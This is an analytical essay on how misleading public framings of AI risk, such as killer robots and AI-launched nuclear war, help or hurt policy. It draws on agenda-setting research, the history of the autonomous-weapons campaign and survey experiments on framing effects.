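# When misleading public framings of AI risk help or hurt sound policy

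## What makes a framing misleading and a policy sound

Public framings of AI risk are the images and stories that people outside the field use to understand what artificial intelligence might do to them. The best known are killer robots, sentient machines and the end of work, and, more recently, warnings of human extinction. Journalists, campaigners, executives and legislators all use these framings, and researchers disagree about how they affect law. Some think a vivid framing, even a partly wrong one, draws lawmakers' attention to a neglected danger. Others think it leads lawmakers to focus on the wrong danger, or to choose the wrong remedy for a real one.

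The American debate over AI and nuclear weapons gives some support to both views. In 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. One sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, said that humans alone should hold the power to launch, "not robots", according to the news site Common Dreams. Hunt's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, called for similar laws and gave the goal as "no Skynet", after the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a categorical ban on AI deciding to launch a nuclear weapon in its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month, according to the Arms Control Association's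 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Whether the robot picture helped policy here depends on where the danger lies. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) argues that policymakers fixate on AI launching the weapons and neglect more realistic threats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, points to automation bias, the tendency of people who work with a machine to stop checking it. A president could make the final decision and still start a war by acting on an AI system's false warning of attack. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) makes a similar point about decision-support systems, which advise commanders but don't fire weapons. It argues that these systems open new routes to escalation that the main risk-reduction efforts did not adequately address. The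 robot picture may have helped to win a sensible but narrow rule. It may also have drawn effort away from a broader one, or made no difference.

### Framing, and when it misleads

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the most useful definition of the term. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular reading of it. A complete frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In the cold war frame of American news, the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was US support for the other side. Markey's two words also come close to a complete frame. The problem is a launch that no human chose, the cause is a machine with the authority to fire, and the remedy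 is a human at the button.

Every description of a risk leaves something out, so selection alone does not make a framing misleading. Entman's main example of framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the sure option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as letting 400 people die, 22 percent did. Both descriptions were true. Saying that a campaign frames its issue is therefore not a criticism of it.

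A framing is misleading when it leads a typical audience to believe something false or unsupported about the size, timing, cause or nature of a risk, even if each sentence in it is true. Advertising law has long used a similar test. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC 1983) asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It considers the net impression of the whole advertisement, including pictures and omissions, and warns that accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. It also judges an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. By the same logic, a Terminator still above a newspaper story may mislead where the same still in a briefing for weapons engineers would not. The analogy is limited because the FTC mostly deals with products that can be tested,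 while much of the argument about AI concerns things that have not happened yet.

People use the word "misleading" for four different faults. The simplest is a false statement, such as "The Pentagon has given a chatbot the launch codes," which a fact-checker could correct in one sentence.

A misleading framing is harder to catch when the statement itself is true. In February 2026 the New York Post ran a headline about "bloodthirsty" AI models that were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Singer concedes that the headline was accurate, since large language models in a King's College London study turned to nuclear weapons in simulated crises 95 percent of the time. But a reader could also conclude that such models are close to making real launch decisions, and nothing in the headline would correct that impression. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty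 have in fact committed themselves to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Research on Covid vaccines, described in CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, provides some evidence that this kind of claim does more damage in total than outright falsehood. Per view, the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more likely to put people off vaccination. But far more people saw unflagged stories that implied harm, such as a report of a rare death after vaccination, and many of these came from mainstream outlets. The researchers weighted each link's effect by its views and estimated that the unflagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, against 0.05 points for the flagged ones. There is no reason to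 expect the same ratio for AI, but accurate stories from respectable outlets seem likely to reach more people than false ones there too.

An exaggeration inflates something real. The FTC generally ignores puffery that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but it acted against a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because buyers would give the phrase some credence alongside the seller's other claims. "The end of work" is a borderline case. Most readers discount it on a book cover, but someone who hears it at a budget hearing may plan around it.

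A disputed forecast differs from the other faults because nobody can yet show that it is wrong. A researcher who says that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years may be mistaken without misleading anyone. The FTC's treatment of opinions is a decent guide here too. An opinion becomes deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if the speaker misstates its basis or their own qualifications, or if the audience reasonably hears it as fact. By that standard, a forecast is fair when presented with its reasons and uncertainty, but may not be when reduced to a headline.

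### Errors of size and errors of cause

What the audience gets wrong also matters for policy. People may recognize the right danger but misjudge its size or timing, or they may misunderstand its cause, target or nature and so focus on the wrong danger or blame the wrong thing for it. This working distinction isn't based on an established theory, and some framings contain both kinds of error.

A framing that gets the cause of a risk wrong is more likely to produce the wrong measure than one that gets its size or timing wrong, because policymakers choose measures to address the cause they have in mind. Suppose a government expects AI to displace a third of office workers in five years, and the true figure is a tenth in fifteen. It will probably spend too much on retraining, and too early, but it can cut the budget or extend the timetable, since retraining was a plausible response. Now suppose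 a government thinks the nuclear danger is a machine that decides to fire, when the larger danger is a frightened human who trusts a machine's warning. It will require a human to authorize any launch. Requiring more humans, or setting stricter penalties for removing them, would not make the warning more reliable. Rules for testing warning systems and training the people who read them would help more.

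Discussions of AI risk can mislead by misidentifying the cause of harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts a warning from the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that these debates can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who drive technological harm. Vivid stories may add to the problem. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that writes personalised stories about how a distant policy risk might change the reader's own life. The stories made consequences concrete but sometimes left institutions and policy causes abstract. Among the responses that described some failure of the tool, 13 percent reported dwelling on a personal predicament and losing sight of science funding, the policy in question. That is a small share of the complaints about one tool, so it shows only that the effect occurs.

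The distinction has exceptions in both directions. A large enough error about the size of a risk changes the choice of measure, because a government that expects disaster next year may use emergency powers it would never consider for a slow problem. And a mistaken belief about the cause sometimes leads to a measure that works. Victorian London built its sewers partly because people blamed foul air for cholera. The disease actually spread through contaminated water, which the sewers carried away.

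### Sound policy and the counterfactual

A policy is sound if it addresses a real harm, is likely to reduce that harm, imposes a proportionate burden, and can be corrected if it turns out wrong. The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions does fairly well by these criteria. Unintended nuclear war is clearly a real harm, and the ban prevents one way it could start. The burden looks low because the US government already promises to keep a human "in the loop", and Congress can amend the text. But the ban addresses only part of the harm, so it seems sound but incomplete. The same draft partly answers the charge of neglect, because it would require testing, human supervision and a repository of incidents for military AI more broadly.

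Policy can fail this test through too little action as well as too much. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, warned that false fears can lead to rules that stifle a technology, or waste time on unnecessary ones. It also warned that false hopes can persuade governments to leave an industry alone when they should step in. *Scary Robots*, a study of public responses to AI, reaches the same two conclusions.

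A sound policy that follows a misleading campaign is weak evidence that the campaign helped. Imagine a country where activists put up posters of a humanoid robot surgeon holding a scalpel over a child, though no hospital has such a machine. Eight months later, parliament requires hospitals to report every error made by diagnostic software and funds a small office to study the reports. The law is good, and the activists take credit for it. But the health ministry had drafted the reporting duty two years before the posters went up, after a coroner's inquiry into a misread scan, and had already secured a date for the vote. The posters may have won over some wavering members, or they may have changed nothing. They may even have made the law worse, because members spent the committee stage on a clause about humanoid surgeons and never discussed the software that schedules operations.

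Determining which of these happened requires looking beyond the law itself to the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened to the policy without the framing. Evidence for this can come from sources such as early drafts, the dates of decisions and a neighbouring country that had the misread scans but no posters. The same caution applies when a bad law follows a misleading campaign, since legislators can write bad laws without one.

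In the nuclear case, the dates suggest that the robot picture doesn't deserve much of the credit. In January 2021, two years before Markey's bill, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official expert body, recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The idea already had serious support, though the picture may have helped it move faster or drawn public interest to it.

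### Three framings and the date of the verdict

Armed forces do want weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, as the killer robot framing suggests. The Senate committee's 2026 draft largely endorsed the Pentagon's support for them. But the framing misleads by giving the weapon a will of its own, when the danger comes mostly from people who field systems they cannot properly test, supervise or stop.

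The sentient AI framing is right that people respond to talking machines as if they had minds, and that whether a machine could have experiences is a serious and unsettled question. But it wrongly treats fluent speech as proof of feeling. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), this habit can lead people to grant a system unwarranted moral standing and can obscure the human decisions behind it.

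The job apocalypse framing is right that AI can take over tasks people do for a living, and that some of those people will need help. But it wrongly reduces the matter to robots replacing workers one for one. The Royal Society says this focus distorts the debate because it leaves out new forms of business and the effects on particular tasks within a job.

These verdicts apply to December 2026, and some would have been different a few years ago. Reassuring framings can go out of date as badly as alarming ones. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many popular stories about AI dealt with matters "decades if not centuries away" from technological reality. Connolly's *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, written soon after the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, placed more independent weapons in the "(way) long-term". Both were trying to calm an overheated debate and had reasonable grounds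 at the time. Eight years later, a Senate committee is drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons and recommending a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, and "centuries" is no longer a sensible guess for human-like AI.

So each framing needs two judgements. We should consider what informed people knew at the time when judging whether a speaker was careful and honest, but use current knowledge to judge whether a law that grew out of the framing should stay in force. These judgements can differ. A campaigner who had no evidence for a warning in 2015 was not being careful, even if the warning later came true.

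### From attention to later trust

A framing can affect policy at six steps, and a good or bad effect at one step does not guarantee the same effect at the next. The framing first has to win attention, as the New York Post headline did. It then has to reach the agenda, the short list of issues that decision-makers work on. Markey's bill put the launch question there in 2023, whatever role the robot image played. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which stories of existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. This is evidence that such stories don't distract individuals, but it doesn't show whether they distract a committee with little time or a funder with a fixed budget.

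Policymakers next choose an instrument, and mistakes about the cause of a risk do most of their damage at this stage. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes how people who warn of an apocalypse from artificial general intelligence push for global containment and for technical work on alignment, meaning methods to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Someone who thinks the danger comes from how companies behave would more naturally ask for liability rules or audits. When policymakers adopt the chosen instrument, they settle its wording. On nuclear weapons, Congress moved from a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to the categorical ban in the 2026 committee draft.

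Correction is the stage after adoption, when legislators amend a misdirected rule, a court strikes it down, or it lapses under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A framing that sped up the original vote can slow correction, because few politicians want to be known for voting to weaken protection against the threat it described.

A misleading framing's effect on later trust is the slowest to appear. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still citing the phrase decades later as an example of an inflated claim. Fear also had lasting effects on the nuclear industry, and some were good. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that dread of nuclear accidents had helped make safety a habit among the people who ran the technology.

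## How an alarming claim reaches the political agenda

Governments hear far more warnings than they can act on, and most of those warnings, true or false, lead to no action. To explain the exceptions, political scientists distinguish between the issues the news media cover, the issues the public thinks important, and the issues officials and legislators are working on. A claim can get wide media coverage without the government ever taking it up. From about 2007 until 2012, warnings about killer robots got that kind of coverage, but governments did not work on the issue.

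### From the news to the public

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw conducted the founding study of agenda-setting during the 1968 US presidential election (published in 1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much attention the voters' main news sources gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking by news coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 for prominent stories, where 1 would be an exact match.

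That number rests on a handful of issues in one town, and it doesn't show that coverage shaped readers' concerns, since editors may have been covering what readers already cared about. Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, described the resulting confusion over cause and direction and ran experiments to settle it. They paid residents of New Haven to watch several days of evening news, and edited extra stories about a single problem into some of the broadcasts. Viewers who saw the extra stories generally came to rate that problem as more important, so at least some of the influence runs from the news to the audience. Stone and McCombs (1981), in *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting*, used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that a topic in the news takes two to six months to become one of the public's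 main concerns.

Ray Funkhouser's study of the 1960s suggests that public attention does not reliably follow danger. Over the decade, coverage in news magazines correlated at 0.78 with what people told Gallup was the country's most important problem, but the coverage tracked events poorly. Stories about Vietnam, for instance, peaked before the fighting did.

Agenda-setting research is usually summarized as showing that the news influences what people think about more than what they think. If that is right, a Terminator headline could raise concern about military AI without persuading anyone that Terminator-like robots are coming. The false part of the framing might then fade while the attention lasts, or it might persist too. The studies don't show which happens, because they measured how important people thought an issue was, not what they believed about it.

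### From concern to government business

In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts know about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. Next, they find out what the solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines, and in the last, long stage the issue gets only occasional attention. Downs noticed that the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement usually outlast it.

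A scare can be brief and still have a lasting effect on policy. One intense legislative session can create an office with a budget, and the office will still be there after people have forgotten the alarming claim that helped create it. Whether that is good depends on whether the office deals with a real harm.

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some bursts of alarm produce laws and others don't. His 1984 book drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems, policies and politics. Statistics, complaints and disasters draw attention to problems. Specialists spend years developing policy proposals, sometimes with no particular problem in mind. Politics shifts with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. When the streams meet, a policy window opens,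 usually briefly, and someone who has been waiting with a proposal can attach it to the current problem.

Officials in a hurry take the proposal that is ready, so the effect of a misleading framing on policy depends a good deal on which proposals have already been drafted. In the invented story of the robot-surgeon posters, the health ministry had already drafted a sensible reporting duty. If its only draft had been a bill on humanoid machines, that might have passed instead.

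Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the events that push problems forward, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, are concentrated on a place or a group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar shocks had different results. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers worked on earthquake policy, and Congress discussed preventing damage. Hurricanes had no such community at the time, and hearings focused on relief for the victims.

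Many of the AI risks that worry people have had no event of this kind for anyone to point to. A film can partly fill the gap by giving people a fictional event to remember.

### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how a memorable example can grow into a mass belief. They started from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall an instance. An availability cascade begins when someone voices an alarming perception. Others repeat it, which makes it easier to recall, so it seems more plausible to the next person who hears it.

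People endorse an alarming claim for two reasons. Some know little about the matter and reasonably take other people's apparent belief as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others have private doubts but speak as if they agree because they want approval or fear censure, which is a reputational cascade. The two reinforce each other, since every doubter who keeps quiet makes the belief look more widely held. Well-informed people can resist the informational pressure but may still stay silent to protect their reputations, even though their objections would have been the most useful.

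Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who set out to start such a cascade. They can be campaigners, companies, journalists or officials, and their motives can be selfish or generous. Environmental groups have used the Three Mile Island accident this way, and business lobbies have used exceptionally large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein argue that these campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to long-neglected problems, but can also lead to widespread error and wasteful laws.

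It is hard to tell which has happened in one of the article's examples of a costly error. In February 1989 the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an environmental group's warning that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, could give children cancer. Apple sales slumped, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food within months. But the US Environmental Protection Agency had already announced plans to end that use, based on a lower estimate of the risk. If the broadcast was wrong, it was wrong about the size of the risk, and it sped up a decision that regulators had already made with less publicity.

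Kuran and Sunstein proposed slowing the path from public alarm to law. They wanted civil servants to be better insulated from mass demands for new rules, and they wanted peer review and a public database where anyone could look up what scientists knew about a risk. They insisted that this need not mean less regulation. But these measures would also delay the response to a justified alarm, and considerable obstacles already slow new policy in most governments.

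### Why governments ignore a problem and then lurch

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examines yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If officials weighed many pieces of evidence and adjusted spending in proportion, those changes would form a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards one. The actual distribution had a much taller peak and much fatter tails, meaning that spending on a programme barely changed in most years but occasionally changed enormously.

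Part of the explanation is psychological. Jones and Baumgartner argue that decision-makers have more information than they can attend to, so they fix on one indicator and neglect the rest. In their example, plenty of information had pointed to problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but policymakers treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out. The other part is institutional. Passing a law takes hearings, bargains and votes, and opponents can block it at many points. They usually succeed until pressure passes a certain level. Then some of them give up, others join the supporters, and the response can exceed what the evidence warranted.

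The model they simulated has a new signal in each period, which stands for how serious the problem looks, and a backlog of earlier signals that went unanswered. C is the threshold that friction creates. λ (lambda) is the share of the pressure that gets a response even below the threshold, and β (beta) is an amplifier. In slightly simplified form:

response = β × (signal + backlog), if signal + backlog is greater than C

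response = λ × β × (signal + backlog), if it is not

Any signal that gets no response is added to the backlog for the next period. Good news counts as a negative signal and shrinks the backlog, so a problem can also fade without a response.

Jones and Baumgartner ran a million periods of random signals through this system. It always produced long quiet periods and sudden jumps when friction was appreciable, but the pattern disappeared when there was no friction. The real budgets were even jumpier than the simulated ones. Jones and Baumgartner attributed this to what the simulation leaves out, including cascades, other self-reinforcing pressures and the limits of officials' own attention. They also tried a simpler version in which the response grows with the cube of the signal, so doubling the signal multiplies the response by eight. This version was meant to imitate a system that resists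 weak pressure and amplifies strong pressure.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark over several decades and found that friction in each country increased at later stages of the policy process. A campaign can therefore expect to get a debate or a hearing much sooner than a statute or a budget.

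### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A welfare ministry uses software that sometimes stops people's payments by mistake. One point is a million pounds a year spent on finding and repairing the errors. The threshold C is 10. Below it, the ministry's spending equals a fifth of the pressure on it (λ = 0.2), and above it, spending equals the full pressure (β = 1). A campaign then doubles the signal.

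| Invented case | Spending needed | Signal without campaign | Spending without campaign | Spending after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, weak signal | 12 | 6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Problem already well known | 11 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Small problem, accurate signal | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Serious problem, wrong cause | 12 | 6 | 1.2 | 12, none of it on the cause |

Exaggeration works best when the honest signal is too weak. Suppose the errors warrant 12 points of spending, but the people who lose their payments are poor and scattered, so their complaints produce a signal of only 6. The ministry spends 1.2. If campaigners claim twice as many victims as there are, the exaggeration makes up for the weak complaints, and both the signal and the spending reach 12.

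The same exaggeration does harm if newspapers have already reported the problem accurately. The signal is then 11, and the ministry is about to spend 11, which is the right amount. Doubling the signal to 22 wastes 11 points that another programme could have used. The small problem is harder to judge. It needs 6 points, but the ministry will spend 1.2 without the exaggeration, which is 4.8 too little, or 12 with it, which is 6 too much. Which mistake is worse depends on how each affects people and how easily the ministry can cut the budget later.

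Doubling the signal is useless when the campaign names the wrong cause. For example, a campaign might put up posters claiming that the software has turned against the poor, and the ministry might respond by devoting 12 points to testing it for hostile intent. If the mistakes actually come from two databases that spell names differently, nobody fixes them. Doubling the signal again would only raise the total devoted to the wrong tests to 24 points.

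The effect of exaggeration also depends on what happens in the second year. In the case of the serious problem with the weak signal, without a campaign, the ministry spends 1.2 in the first year, which leaves a backlog of 4.8. If another year of complaints adds 6, the total of 10.8 passes the threshold and the ministry spends 10.8. Exaggeration would then have only brought action forward by a year. But if the second year brings good news worth minus 3, the pressure falls to 1.8, spending drops to 0.36, and only the exaggerating campaign would have led to action.

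The campaign that named the wrong cause looks worse over two years than over one. The 12 points of useless tests it prompted cleared the backlog of pressure, and officials believe they have dealt with the matter. The next year's 6 points of complaints therefore fall short of the threshold again. Without the campaign, the ministry would have spent 10.8 points that year, probably on something closer to the real fault.

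Nobody can measure a political signal in points, so the numbers make this look more exact than it is. Jones and Baumgartner's model covers only how much a government responds, and the idea of a wrong target is added here. Campaigners also rarely know where the threshold is, and those who believe the honest signal is too weak will always see a reason to exaggerate.

### Killer robots before the campaign

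The campaign against killer robots is a useful test because the frightening picture circulated for years before any influential organisation took up the cause. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began calling in 2007 for a global code of conduct on weapons that choose their own targets. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They asked the organisations that had campaigned successfully against landmines and cluster bombs for help. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross turned them down because the subject seemed "too science-fiction". According to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), no campaigning organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda as late as spring 2011.

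In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new technologies and the laws of war. A month later the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch, where staff circulated it for about a year without much urgency. In early 2012 Article 36, a small British organisation, became the first campaigning group to call for a ban. On 17 November that year seven groups, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, written with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic.

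The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013, after a conference attended by thirty organisations. At the launch, a friendly humanoid robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. On 15 November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject the following May.

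Some of the theories fit this history poorly. Journalists had been using Terminator images since 2007, many times longer than Stone and McCombs's two to six months, and Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who followed the issue from that year, still described the public as barely aware of these weapons. The issue seems to have passed from a few academics to a few campaigners to diplomats, with little attention from the general public. Birkland's theory also explains little here, since there was no focusing event. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen add that there were no victims to photograph and no friendly government to sponsor a treaty.

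Kingdon's three-streams model is a better explanation, although it's easy to find the three streams in any success after the fact. The landmine and cluster bomb campaigns had left a ready-made proposal for a complete ban and people who knew how to pursue one. The cluster bomb treaty came into force in August 2010, which freed some of those people for other work.

In autumn 2012, seven groups agreed to form the coalition two days before the report came out. *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter's introduction in World Politics Review to a book on how such causes advance, counts nine well-known organisations on the new steering committee within a month of the report. From outside, this can look like a cascade, with organisations copying one another, even when they planned it together.

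### The label and the organisation behind it

Carpenter explains the sudden change by arguing that a few central organisations decide which causes advance. Her 2014 book, *'Lost' Causes*, examines why some issues attract global attention and others don't. In one of its cases, killer robots, experts lobbied for years without success until such an organisation adopted the issue. Her earlier research had found that whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross committee were involved mattered more than any other factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. On the day Human Rights Watch published its report, she predicted on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that killer robots would now move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. The prediction held up, which is some evidence for her explanation, since she made it five months before the London launch.

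Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the same events differently. They studied six disarmament campaigns through interviews, links between websites and the careers of individual campaigners. They found that large organisations often wait to see whether an issue catches on, then hurry to join so they don't lose control of it. On their account, Article 36's call for a ban in early 2012 prompted Human Rights Watch to act. They also point to a small set of professionals who carry their methods from one campaign to the next. Seven of the eight groups they list on the first steering committee had worked on the landmine campaign or were led by people who had.

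The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. A small group may well have pushed others to move faster, as the memo's year-long drift suggests. But Article 36's call produced no coalition until Human Rights Watch was ready to publish. The strongest evidence against Carpenter is the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, which began in 2006 and 2007 with a physicians' organisation, without any vetting by the supposed gatekeepers. States adopted a treaty in 2017. So a campaign doesn't always need the support of Human Rights Watch, but the one against killer robots probably did, because serious people were embarrassed to be associated with the issue.

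*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) examines how science fiction affects real policy, drawing on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of key campaign events. Some of its findings had already appeared in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Campaigning organisations had refused ICRAC's early requests because of the hype about autonomous weapons, fearing that critics would accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. Article 36's statement even included a line answering readers who might dismiss the issue as science fiction. For about five years, then, the robot image seems to have kept the issue off the agenda of the organisations best able to promote it.

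The campaigners chose the name "killer robots" partly in self-defence, because critics and headline writers were going to bring up the Terminator anyway. One veteran, Marc Garlasco, compared the choice to wearing an insult as armour. The campaigners used the name in press releases, where ordinary readers would understand it. In reports and in meetings with governments, they wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, another of her posts, Carpenter attributes most of the science-fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers. At the first UN meeting, in May 2014, she heard no campaigner mention Robocop or the Terminator from the floor. The speakers who did were defending the weapons, and used the films to make their opponents look silly.

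Much of this account needs caution because it rests on what campaigners said about their own motives to a researcher who was defending them against the charge of scaremongering. They had good reason to play down the films. But the documents do support them on one point, which is that *Losing Humanity* narrowed the subject considerably. Earlier critics had confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and raised a wide range of objections. In it, Human Rights Watch classified weapons by whether a human chooses the targets, supervises the machine or has no part in the attack, and concentrated on the danger to civilians. Anyone who read beyond the subtitle would have got a fairly accurate idea of the problem.

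The sober version also had a weakness, because Human Rights Watch presented a disputed forecast as fact. A commenter on Carpenter's post complained that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines could never do, such as recognising a frightened civilian's intentions. Improvements in machines weaken a case for a ban that depends on their incompetence, but not the argument that people should answer for killing.

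The label "killer robots" can't have been enough by itself to put the weapons on the political agenda. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch recalled that Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, coined the term, but Sparrow had already published a philosophical article called "Killer Robots" in 2007. The words and the pictures were available for years without political effect. In 2012, people with more standing began using them. An organisation with a record of winning treaties could risk ridicule by using a lurid name, because people were likely to take its lawyers seriously anyway, and the name then became an advantage, at least with the press. Its effect on public opinion is less certain. A 2013 survey that Carpenter reports found Americans about equally opposed to the weapons under either name.

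It is harder to say whether the label influenced the diplomats. Many of the same people had started the International Network on Explosive Weapons in March 2011, under a much less catchy name. Explosive weapons already had many real victims, yet the network took more than eleven years to get a political declaration, while the killer robots campaign had its UN meeting approved in under seven months. But armies use explosive weapons every day and have much to lose from limits on them, whereas in 2013 governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a few days of discussion about weapons that hardly existed. The campaign had won the kind of response that demands least of governments, as Baumgartner and colleagues' results would suggest, and this probably explains the difference in speed more than the name does.

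Human Rights Watch's standing also affected what the campaign asked for. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, ICRAC had favoured regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy. According to Carpenter's post, however, ICRAC proposed a norm against deployment as early as 2010. The coalition demanded a ban on development, production and use, the remedy its leading members knew from landmines and cluster bombs. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. She meant that her organisation works to protect civilians from weapons, not to limit arsenals.

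## Whether alarming framings change public opinion

Critics of the campaign against killer robots thought its name worked by frightening people. Shortly before the London launch, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify a highly complex subject. Carpenter pointed out that this complaint depends on whether people fear or oppose the weapons more when they hear them called killer robots, which researchers can test.

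The standard way to test whether a framing changes public opinion is a survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to see different texts or images, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the text or image.

### The killer robots label

In 2013 the polling company YouGov put two of Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans, and she published the results on Duck of Minerva. The first asked how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version in dry military language about weapons, and half read about "lethal robots". The second asked whether they supported a campaign that half saw named as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and half saw described as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed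 the weapons in both versions, nearly 40 percent of them strongly.

A survey of this size can rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each half, the results for the two versions would have to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The frightening name could have turned three or four more people in every hundred against the weapons without Carpenter detecting it. Most respondents also disliked the weapons already, so there were fewer people whose minds the name could change.

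Kevin Young and Carpenter took up the question again in a 2018 journal article, which they summarised on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before the questions on autonomous weapons, as a reminder of the films and series, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the words "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in their summary.

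The finding about fans is weaker than the finding about everyone else because the study randomized only the order of the questions, not who watched Terminator films. People who choose to watch many of them may differ from others in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The two null results may also not be independent, since Young and Carpenter refer to an "earlier exploratory analysis" and both reports describe 1,000 Americans.

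When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. People don't always know where their fears come from, so films may still have influenced them. But the answers suggest that most opponents had reasons they could defend without appealing to science fiction.

### What the weapon is said to do

Claims about what the weapons would do in war affect opinion more clearly than their name does. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defends an experiment that varied the military situation. Among people asked without any context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher in the groups that first read either that the weapons would protect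 American troops or that they would work better than the alternatives.

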